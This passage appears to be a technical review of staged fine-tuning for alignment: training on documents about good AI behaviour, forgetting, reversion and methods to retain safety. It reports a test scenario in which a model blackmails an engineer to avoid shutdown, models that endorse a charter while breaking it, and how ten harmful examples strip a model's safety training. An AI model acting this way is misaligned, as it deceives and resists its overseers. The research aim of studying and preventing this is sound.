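Baines and colleagues then changed 164 of the 8,192 voyage examples, or 2%, so that the clerk broke the charter by picking the cheapest crew. GLM-4.5-Air went from following the charter 90% of the time to 13%. In the opposite test, after 164 examples favouring the charter, the profit-trained model picked the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. Adding more documents made the models only slightly more resistant to these changes.

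This is less strange than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both rules. The profit rule therefore fitted the whole dataset, while the charter rule taught by the documents conflicted with 164 examples. The experiment shows that documents can't protect a model from a consistent bias in its demonstrations, but it is weaker evidence about random errors. In another run, 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit, and most of the documents' effect disappeared. However, those examples also directly taught the model to choose each rule about half the time.

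A real set of alignment examples may well contain a consistent bias, for instance if the people who wrote it tend to reward agreement with the user. Baines and colleagues also replaced some of the Model Spec Midtraining examples with responses that violated the specification. The method was much less resistant to these than the original paper had reported, although Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct the contrary examples and the training code.

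Developers also can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, so they hope that documents will cover the rest. Baines and colleagues tested this with examples that clearly favoured the charter but never depended on two of its seven clauses. The models learned the five demonstrated clauses fully with or without the documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses without working through cases.

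The result was worse with a second set of documents, which described Python 4, a fictional programming language with rules such as ending each line with two semicolons. Fine-tuning on examples that used four of the rules made the models less likely to follow four other rules that appeared only in the documents.

Asking a model about its values would not have revealed these failures. The version of GLM-4.5-Air that followed the charter 13% of the time discussed and endorsed it about as readily as the version that followed it 90% of the time. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* similarly reports that early document-trained versions of Gemini 3 Flash could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

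### Safety text during pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added such documents earlier and in much larger amounts. They suspected that models learn to expect bad behaviour from AI because so much online writing describes it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. For one model they added 5.5 billion tokens of stories, articles and other documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well.

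Each test question offered the models an aligned and a misaligned action. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with added documents chose it 9% of the time. The documents had been generated from these questions, but the result was similar on questions held back from document generation, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most text about AI from the training data helped less, lowering the rate to 31% on the first set of questions and 22% on the held-back set.

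All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with added documents chose it 9% of the time. The gain clearly survived this second stage, but the stage was large and not closely related to the test. It included about 150,000 safety conversations and 26,000 safety preference pairs, mostly about refusing to help with misuse rather than about an AI's own deception or pursuit of power. The experiment therefore shows that the documents' effect can last, but not that the documents make a few relevant demonstrations more effective.

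The documents also worked when added after the main training run. Because each full run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, Tice and colleagues tried training the finished ordinary model on a final billion tokens, half from the documents and half from replayed text. After SFT and DPO, this version chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version that had documents throughout.

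The models trained on the documents scored lower on average across seven ability benchmarks, with 45% when the documents were used throughout training and 47% when they were used only at the end, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. The late version lost more on MMLU, a set of exam questions, where it scored 47% compared with the ordinary model's 53%. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

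In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests. They had language models rewrite unsafe web pages to explain the dangers, which produced about 100 billion tokens. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then into lessons about why the request was wrong. They used this material to pretrain models with 1.7 billion parameters.

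These models and a model pretrained on raw web text looked about equally safe after ordinary safety tuning. They differed after the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless school maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
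| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| As above, with refusals | 25.1% |
| As above, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

The model trained on only the safest text did worst, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise harmful material. Maini and colleagues reached a rate of about 8% by also placing a special marker throughout unsafe text in pretraining. As the model writes an answer, their decoding method drops the continuations most likely to lead to the marker. When they introduced the marker only during instruction tuning, the rate was about 30%. Average accuracy on nine ability benchmarks was 42.9% with the rewritten text, refusals and lessons, and 42.8% with raw text.

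A developer who checked the models only after safety tuning would have concluded that the first stage was useless. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of hidden benefit from mixing some of the post-training data into pretraining.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same materials to study timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing the safety material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60% or never. The models trained only on safe text until the safety material was introduced. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models both before and after instruction tuning. After further training on maths, starting after 20% was best. With the marker-based decoding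 method, including the material from the beginning was usually best.

Starting earlier also gives the model more safety material in total, so these runs don't isolate the effect of timing. Quantity alone can't explain the results, though, because the models with the most safety material were not consistently the safest. Average accuracy on seven ability benchmarks was 37.2% with safety material from the start and 36.1% with none, so the material didn't obviously reduce ability here either.

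### Does the effect survive reinforcement learning?

Modern reasoning models go through a great deal of reinforcement learning after SFT, but neither Tice and colleagues nor Maini and colleagues tested this stage. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports the most direct test. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, and a second on the same amount of text about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions.

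On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original work. On more realistic tests of chat behaviour, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour had no consistent advantage over the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour. Both did at least as well as the copy trained without the documents, which suggests that any benefit came from training on documents about alignment, whether they described good or bad behaviour. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The documents did not noticeably change ability in science or programming.

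This is a serious negative result for the documents alone. But OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, so there were no alignment examples for them to prepare the model for.

Baines and colleagues did include a relevant second stage, and their results also depended on the training method. They used Gemma 4 26B and voyages where both rules gave the same answer. After SFT, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 34 points more often than the control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, its lead was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

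Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had more success. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have. They then used SFT on a small, general set of conversations. In a scenario where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, a large set of such documents lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

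The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, with models first trained on the documents staying ahead of one that wasn't. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in maths and code, and Baines and colleagues' rewarded choices that fitted both rules. The results are compatible if later training preserves the documents' effect when it rewards the behaviour the documents encourage, and lets the effect fade when it doesn't. Differences between the documents may also matter, since Anthropic's explained the values of a particular assistant, while OpenAI's described fictional AIs making good or bad choices. No experiment has yet tested these explanations separately.

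### Documents or better demonstrations?

To justify the first stage, training on documents should help more than using the same amount of compute to train on additional demonstrations. None of these projects made that comparison, but several results are relevant to it.

When a developer can demonstrate a behaviour directly, demonstrations are far more efficient than documents. The 164 contrary examples in the voyage experiment had more effect than documents with hundreds of times as many tokens, and models learned the five demonstrated clauses equally well without documents. The reason to use documents is to teach behaviour that the demonstrations omit or leave ambiguous.

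Good demonstrations can greatly reduce harmful behavior. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three kinds of tempting scenario, and it chose a harmful action 22% of the time. Training it on 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted temptation lowered this rate only to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens it fell to about 1%.

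Another dataset achieved the same 1% with only 3 million tokens. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the examples were quite unlike the test. Claude had rewritten each response to fit the constitution better, and without this improvement in quality the rate was 19%. These results are a high standard for any first stage to beat, but they can't be compared directly with the fall in blackmail from 65% to 19%, because training on the documents started from a less thoroughly trained model and the test was different.

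Documents may be useful partly because of their format. Kutasov and colleagues converted documents about the constitution into questions and answers with much the same content and trained separate models on each version. Training on the documents taught facts about the constitution better and led to fewer invented facts. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. They suggest that models normally pick up facts from documents, whereas unfamiliar claims in an assistant's answers may teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

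Google DeepMind tried both kinds of data on Gemini 3 Flash. Demonstrations improved results on all four of its alignment tests, which covered situations unlike the training conversations. Documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of demonstrations. The final models showed no significant loss of ability, but the researchers first spent many weeks on versions that either brought no benefit or badly damaged the model's other skills. They suspect that it helped to start from a pretrained model instead of one already trained to chat, and to explain in the source description when one trait should give way to another. One early set of demonstrations taught the model to ask for clarification so often that it did so even when asked to add 1 and 1, but such a fault is easier to find and correct in a small dataset than in millions of documents.

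## What does a model forget from the first stage, and how fast?

Within tens or hundreds of updates in a second stage, a model often stops producing the kinds of output that the new data leaves out, but it can keep the underlying knowledge for much longer. Developers want it to forget some of what it learned earlier, such as the errors in forum votes or weak labels, but to keep the breadth of the large dataset and any earlier safety training. The same updates cause both wanted and unwanted forgetting, because the loss on the new data doesn't distinguish old mistakes from old strengths.

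### Output changes long before knowledge does

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured a model's output and its internal representations separately. They used an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly which rules the model had learned. Each sequence starts as a single symbol, which expands into a pair. Each symbol in that pair expands into another pair, and after four levels there are 16 visible tokens. Every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, much as a writer can express one idea in several ways.

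The researchers trained a small transformer on a million batches of these sequences. They then deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. The new data contained no penalty for using a deleted expansion.

They had the model write sequences and counted how often it used deleted rules. The rate fell from about 50% to nearly zero. To measure the representations, they replaced one expansion in a sequence with a deleted one that had the same meaning, then compared the model's hidden activations before and after the swap. A similarity near 1 means that the model still treats the two expansions as equivalent. After the model had stopped writing deleted rules, the similarity stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more updates before it began to fall. During that time, when deleted rules appeared earlier in a sequence, the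 model still predicted the last token almost as well as possible.

The deleted rules disappeared from the output one level at a time, starting with those closest to the visible tokens. The time this took for level ℓ was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of expansions kept. When k was 3, top-level rules took about five times as long to disappear as bottom-level rules. Luo and colleagues suggest that high-level rules affect the next token less and so produce a weaker training signal, but their derivation properly covers only the bottom level.

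### The effect of halving the learning rate

Output and representations also respond differently to the learning rate η. The researchers used Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that each update moves a parameter by roughly η. If the updates keep pointing the same way, a parameter moves a distance of about ηt in t updates. If they point in random directions, most of the movement cancels and the distance is about η√t. The number of updates needed to move a distance d is therefore

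consistent updates: t = d / η

random updates: t = (d / η)²

The output followed the first formula and the representations followed the second, at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of updates before the output changes and quadruples the number before the representations change. For example, changes that came after 1,000 and 100,000 updates would come after 2,000 and 400,000. A lower learning rate therefore lengthens the period in which the model no longer shows a behaviour but still has the knowledge behind it.

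A lower learning rate also causes less drift for the same change in output. Halving the rate and doubling the number of updates keeps the consistent movement the same but reduces the random movement to 71% of its original size.

To check whether noise causes the slow forgetting, Luo and colleagues changed the training loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued pressure against the deleted rules was not the cause.

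Weight decay can make the representations disappear sooner, because it shrinks the weights away from their pretrained values over about 1/(ηλ) updates, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η at 0.0001 and λ at 0.1, this is 100,000 updates, and halving the learning rate doubles it. When this time was shorter than the time noise would have taken to erase the representations, they disappeared at the rate set by weight decay instead. Weight decay did not affect how fast the output changed.

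### Forgetting French

In a test on real language, Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on web documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French. They then trained it on English alone. Well before 100 updates, the model had almost stopped writing French. Its internal representations still separated coherent French sentences from scrambled ones until about update 100, and did so less well after that.

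The researchers also tried to restore the model's French by training it on the bilingual data again. A model that had received 100 English-only updates recovered almost immediately. After 1,000 updates or more, relearning French took far longer, almost as long as for a model that had only ever seen English. The pattern was similar for English and Turkish, and in models trained without weight decay. In larger Qwen models for writing code, which the researchers trained to drop certain formatting styles, this separation between output and representations appeared only in some cases.

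The slow loss began much earlier here than in the grammar, after about 100 updates. At about 33,000 tokens per update, that is 3.3 million tokens, or 10,000 examples of 330 tokens each. A second stage of ordinary size could reach that point if its learning rate were as high as in this experiment, 0.00006. The Bilibili model's SFT used 0.00001. If the inverse-square rule applied, that rate would delay the slow loss to about 3,600 updates, far more than the roughly 470 needed for three passes over 5,000 examples in batches of 32.

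This estimate is rough, because the researchers tested the rule on the grammar and not on the bilingual model, and the Bilibili model is much larger. But it suggests that a small second stage may suppress what the model learned in the noisy stage without removing it. A preference model that learned from forum votes to favour long answers could stop showing this bias and still relearn it quickly from a small amount of additional biased data.

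A prompt may not easily bring the knowledge back. When the researchers prompted the grammar model with the first half of a sequence, which contained deleted rules, it continued almost entirely with kept rules. More training did bring the deleted rules back. After the fast change but before the slow one, the model relearned the upper three levels faster than an untrained model learned them. It lost most of this advantage once its representations had decayed.

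The experiment also differs from staged alignment training because its second stage only left out old rules, whereas careful labels often contradict cheap ones. When Luo and colleagues replaced the rules at one level with new ones, the model had to relearn that level and those above it, but they leave a full analysis of this case to later work.

### Knowledge that disappears and returns

Old knowledge can also come back while a model is training on the new data. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a transformer facts about two groups of fictional people, A and B, drawing each group's answers, such as home towns, from a separate list. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Its recall of facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered although those facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

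They trace the collapse to a shift that all the facts share. Early in the second stage, every new example favours answers from B's list. The questions closely resemble one another, so each update moves the model's internal state in the same direction for all of them. The facts about A are still stored, but the model now favours answers from B's list.

Later, as the model learns the new facts one by one, the shared shift starts to interfere. Normalisation layers hold the size of the model's internal state fixed, so a large shared part leaves little room for the part that identifies each fact. Training therefore reverses some of the shift, and the old facts become accessible again. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep building up and cause the lasting decline. When the researchers subtracted the shared change from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline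 remained.

The same collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. Recall of old facts recovered when the new facts assigned random employers and cities to invented people. It did not recover when the new facts were about real products, whose names often hint at the manufacturer. The shared shift keeps helping the model with such facts, so training does not reverse it. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change to each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts, which shows that they were still stored in the model.

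The recovery depended on how well the model had learned the new facts rather than on a fixed number of updates. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper. A developer who stops the second stage at the lowest point of such a collapse could wrongly conclude that the model has lost most of its earlier knowledge. Alignment datasets may well produce shared shifts, since their answers often have something in common, such as a refusal or a particular tone.

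### Do models revert towards the larger dataset?

If a second stage only suppresses earlier behaviour, later training may bring it back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned from the largest dataset, which is normally the pretraining data.

Their argument treats a language model as a way to compress text, since a better prediction of the next token allows a shorter code for it. Suppose a model trains on a large dataset D₁, a small alignment dataset D₂ and a little further data D₃. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both earlier datasets less well. Up to a constant factor,

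rate of worsening on D₂ = (size of D₁ / size of D₂) × rate of worsening on D₁

If the pretraining data is 100,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about 100,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weak spring (the alignment data) much further than the stiff one (the pretraining data).

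However, the theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, so it can't predict what happens when the small dataset comes last. Order mattered in the one-parameter example, where the last labels outweighed a much larger number of earlier ones. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution of text, which the researchers name as the theory's main limitation.

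In one of their staged experiments, they saved three successive versions of a model during SFT and had each version answer new prompts. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The differences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, and the loss also depends on how predictable each version's answers are, so this is only indirect evidence that models tend to revert towards their pretrained state.

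In another experiment, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The pattern was the same with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

The second dataset taught the opposite of the first, so some decline was certain whether or not models revert. The faster decline after more safe training is harder to explain that way, and it supports the idea that models revert. But Ji and colleagues did not test whether unrelated data has the same effect.

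Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested this in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on sets of safe answers that ranged from a fixed template to many styles, and then on the harmless instructions in Alpaca. Safety declined here too, and from the same level of safety, it declined faster in models trained on less varied safe answers.

Their theory explains why variety matters. In a simplified case where training on one token affects only that token, the pull on an aligned model is

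pull = −S × Σ pᵢ² + (1 − S) × Σ qⱼ²

S is the probability that the model responds as intended. The pᵢ are its next-token probabilities when it responds as intended, and the qⱼ are its next-token probabilities otherwise. A negative value pulls the model away from the intended behaviour. Suppose S is 0.9 and unintended responses start with any of ten equally likely tokens, so the sum of the qⱼ² is 0.1. The value is −0.89 if every intended response starts with the same token, and −0.08 if intended responses also start with any of ten equally likely tokens.

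Reversion also affects bad behaviour, so it is not a weakness specific to alignment. When the researchers made models broadly misaligned by training them on bad responses, a few updates on harmless data removed most of the misbehaviour.

Training also leaves some effect after a model returns to its old behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained models on one kind of data, then on the opposite kind until their scores were back near the starting point, and then on the first kind again. Models with a longer first stage relearned the behaviour faster, although all of them had restarted from similar scores. This held for safe answers, positive and negative reviews, and misaligned responses. A simple pull towards pretraining can't explain this, because the models still differed after their scores had converged.

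The compression argument predicts that a model will return to the behaviour it learned from the larger dataset. In staged fine-tuning, that means pretrained behaviour, not the errors of the first fine-tuning stage, because pretraining data vastly outnumbers even millions of forum votes. The evidence supports the weaker claim that those errors can return because the model may still contain traces of them, which make them quick to relearn.

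### Safety training lost in 25 updates

Loss of safety behaviour is the best-known example of this fragility. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on harmless datasets such as Alpaca also weakened the safety of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, though less.

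The problem persists in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave some copies extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples, mostly harmful requests paired with refusals, and then fine-tuned every copy on harmless Alpaca examples. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from a benchmark by Qi and colleagues.

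| Model and extra safety examples | Before Alpaca | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama, 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen, 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

Training on the 100 examples took only 25 updates, with five passes in batches of 20. Copies of both models trained on the 256 extra safety examples got a perfect score, but after the harmless training they were less safe than copies trained without the extra examples. The same happened with both models when the harmless data came from Dolly, another instruction dataset. Small sets of refusals are probably similar to the narrow data that Huang and colleagues found least durable.

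These settings were harsh, with a learning rate two and a half times that of the safety training. The Llama model without extra safety examples also fell from 68.6% to 55.0% on MMLU exam questions after 100 examples, and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guessing would score about 25%, so a developer would probably notice the damage. The training method also matters. With low-rank adapters, the Llama copy with 10,000 extra safety examples complied with 11.0% of harmful requests after 100 Alpaca examples and 31.2% after 5,000.

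Carefully selecting the harmless data only partly helps. Guo and colleagues used two existing methods to pick the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The Llama copies fine-tuned on these examples still complied with 53% to 71% of harmful requests.

Most of the lost safety behaviour seems to have been suppressed rather than erased. Ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 harmless ones. The researchers also recovered part of the behaviour without retraining, by making each response begin with an apology. This reduced compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama copy trained on 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the copy trained on 10,000.

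Guo and colleagues also measured the model's preference for refusing or helping at its intermediate layers. After the harmless training, the signal for words that begin a refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for words that begin a helpful answer became even stronger. They then copied the safe model's final-layer activations into the damaged model, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. This test is less informative than it sounds, because the output depends directly on the final layer. The quick recovery is better evidence that the model had kept what it needed to refuse.

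The pattern also appears in audio models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to as much as 87%. The models could still detect harmful requests but no longer refused them.

### Why a good score straight after the second stage is not enough

Testing a model right after the second stage shows only how it currently responds to the test prompts. The copies with 256 extra safety examples had a perfect score at that point but became the least safe in the comparison after just 25 harmless updates. Similarly, Maini and colleagues found that the benefit of including safety text in pretraining appeared only after further training on maths.

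A model can also lose correct answers without its average score falling. If it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after the second stage, it may have kept all 60 answers, or it may have lost 15 and gained 15 others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) therefore counts answers that change from right to wrong separately from those that change from wrong to right. In its experiments, SFT and reinforcement learning on pretrained models brought moderate to large gains in maths and logic, with low to moderate forgetting. When the starting model was already instruction-tuned, small datasets caused little change in either direction, and larger ones had mixed effects.

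Even these counts measure only output. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on an old task can collapse while the model still has the knowledge. In its main experiment, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates on a new task. The researchers then retrained the model for one pass on half of the old data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the untrained half should be near zero if the model had lost the knowledge and near 100% if it had kept it. They concluded that the model had not really lost the knowledge.

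A developer could use a similar test to look for errors left over from a noisy first stage. After the second stage, they would briefly train a copy of the model on a few examples that contain the old error and measure how quickly the error returns. They would need to compare that speed with that of an otherwise identical model that skipped the first stage, because some errors are easy to learn anyway. In the bilingual experiment, even a model that had seen only English learned French faster than an untrained one, so fast relearning alone doesn't prove that a model remembers anything.

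## How can the gains of the first stage be kept?

Developers can keep much of what a model learned earlier by mixing old data into the second stage, limiting how much that stage changes the model, or training the model on its own answers. Most of these methods preserve the bad lessons along with the good ones. This was a minor problem in most experiments so far, which tried to protect abilities or safety training from a later task, but it matters more in staged fine-tuning because the first-stage data is noisy.

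### Replaying old data

OpenAI used replay for InstructGPT, an assistant built from GPT-3 with SFT and RLHF, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. RLHF had lowered the model's scores on several public language tests. The researchers therefore trained on pretraining text at the same time, making this objective as large as possible:

objective = reward − β × log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) + γ × log π(pretraining text)

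Here π_SFT is the model after SFT, β is the weight of the usual RLHF penalty, and γ is the weight of the pretraining text. In trial runs, one value of γ reversed the losses on two reading tests with little reduction in reward. Raising β instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores. The finished models did worse than the trials suggest and still trailed GPT-3 on both tests and in translation.

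The smallest finished model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was also slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size, while the larger ones were more truthful. This one exception is weak evidence, but web text does contain the misconceptions this test covers.

In the one-parameter model, replay can bring back errors. Mixing five more cheap labels with the twenty careful ones raises the remaining bias from 12% to about 26%. Further training on the same mixture can't bring the average bias below 20%, the share of replayed labels.

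A developer could instead replay old prompts with better answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, show how much the choice of answers matters. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German-language summaries and science questions, one task after another. To the 5,000 examples of each task they added the same 500 safety examples, made up of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The loss was

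loss = task loss + β × loss on the stored answers + α × squared difference from the original model's outputs

The outputs are the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities. With only the β term, the success rate of harmful requests on Mistral was 51.1 points lower than before any fine-tuning, but the refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose by 53.4 points. With only the α term, the two rates changed by 5.4 and 5.1 points. Llama showed the same contrast. Adding both terms left the task scores largely unchanged, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the extra refusals.

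Training a model to match its earlier outputs preserves its earlier behaviour, while training it on stored answers can teach it something new. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of protecting safety training while a model learned maths, sentiment classification or code. Replay with output matching worked best, even when the new data contained some harmful examples. The model had just had safety training, so its outputs were worth copying. After a first stage of training on forum votes or weak labels, the same method would help to preserve the mistakes the model learned from them.

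Replay can also improve performance on the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang trained models with 150 million parameters on web text and then on 4 million tokens of instructions, maths or code, keeping the total number of updates fixed. To match the loss achieved with the best amount of replay, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much data for instructions, 1.49 times as much for maths and 1.09 times as much for code. The learning-rate schedule can reverse the benefit of mixing in old data, but here each stage had its own tuned schedule.

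Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replay helps. Training is briefly unstable after the switch to new data, and replay slightly reduces this instability. A model also easily overfits a small, noisy sample. The benefit depended on the new data being unfamiliar. When the first stage already contained three quarters of the new data, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm.

The effect also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B models. Mixing general instruction data into training on web navigation raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points from 32.9%, and replaying general text while training on Basque raised scores on a reasoning test by up to 2 points. Both tests measure ability rather than alignment. Replay also lengthens training. If it makes up a share ρ of the second stage, that stage needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many updates, so a share of one half doubles the number of updates.

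Broader data does not always prevent forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal data with training on a general mixture of instructions and preferences. The general mixture had no consistent advantage, and models trained on it became worse at refusing unsafe requests.

### Penalties on moving away

A penalty adds a pull towards the earlier model to every update. Elastic weight consolidation, one of the six methods that Alssum and colleagues tested, uses this loss:

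loss = loss on new data + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

θᵢ is one of the model's parameters, θᵢ,old is its value after the earlier stage, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the loss on the old task is to that parameter. The penalty adds λ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old) to the gradient, so the pull grows with distance and is strongest on the parameters that mattered most before.

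In the one-parameter model, a penalty with λF = 0.25 stops the average estimate four fifths of the way from its old value to the value the careful labels support, so 20% of the bias remains however long the second stage lasts. A weaker penalty leaves less bias but also protects less of what the model learned earlier.

The evidence on safety is mixed. Alssum and colleagues, who trained on one new task at a time, report that all the approaches they adapted, including this penalty, left models safer than standard fine-tuning did. But *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) measured safety across a sequence of tasks and found that penalties based on Fisher information did not preserve it. Penalising changes in the output probabilities helped very little. Leaving out the training examples with the largest gradients worked better, because those examples did most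 to reverse the safety training.

Penalties on weight changes may fail because the size of those changes poorly predicts how much the model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested several possible predictors of forgetting in a small image classifier. Weight changes scaled by Fisher information explained 58% of the variation in forgetting. The KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the earlier model, explained 96%. They measured it on the new task, so a developer can track it without old data.

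Penalising KL divergence may not be enough to keep these gains. InstructGPT was trained with a KL penalty, and strengthening it lowered reward more than replay did. A strong penalty can keep the divergence small by preventing the model from learning the new task.

### Adapters and averaged weights

Low-rank adapters restrict the update to the product of two thin matrices, added to the fixed original matrix W:

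new matrix = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, B and A together have about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The developer can recover the earlier model exactly by removing the adapter.

Removing an adapter can undo forgetting, but using one doesn't prevent it. Guo and colleagues found that adapters reduced the loss of safety in their experiments. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used rank-16 adapters in all their runs, and without replay both models ended up less safe than they started in all six task orders. Feng and colleagues found that, in small models, training all the weights generally gave a better balance of learning and retention than using adapters. O-LoRA, a variant that keeps new adapters separate from earlier ones, preserved safety well in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, but it requires changes to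 the model's architecture.

Averaging works after training is over. The developer combines the weights from before and after a stage:

θ = (1 − a) × θ_before + a × θ_after

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B, whose abilities had declined during RLHF. Averaging gave the best trade-off between alignment and retained abilities among a wide range of methods. The best proportions differed between layers, so the paper also proposes using different values of a for different parts of the model. A developer can try many values of a without further training.

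Averaging also brings back part of what the second stage corrected. In the one-parameter model, setting a to 0.8 undoes a fifth of the correction, so replay, penalties and averaging all amount to stopping the second stage partway. In a language model, they can do better than that only to the extent that the useful knowledge and the errors depend on different weights.

### Training on the model's own answers

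SFT usually pulls a model towards answers that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning mostly changes the balance among answers the model already gives.

Suppose an image classifier gives the digit 4 a probability of 40%, the digit 8 20%, and odd digits the remaining 40%. In the new task, any even digit is correct. Reinforcement learning can end at 67% for 4 and 33% for 8, which keeps their old ratio. SFT with 8 as the only label pushes the probability of 4 towards zero, although the task doesn't require it.

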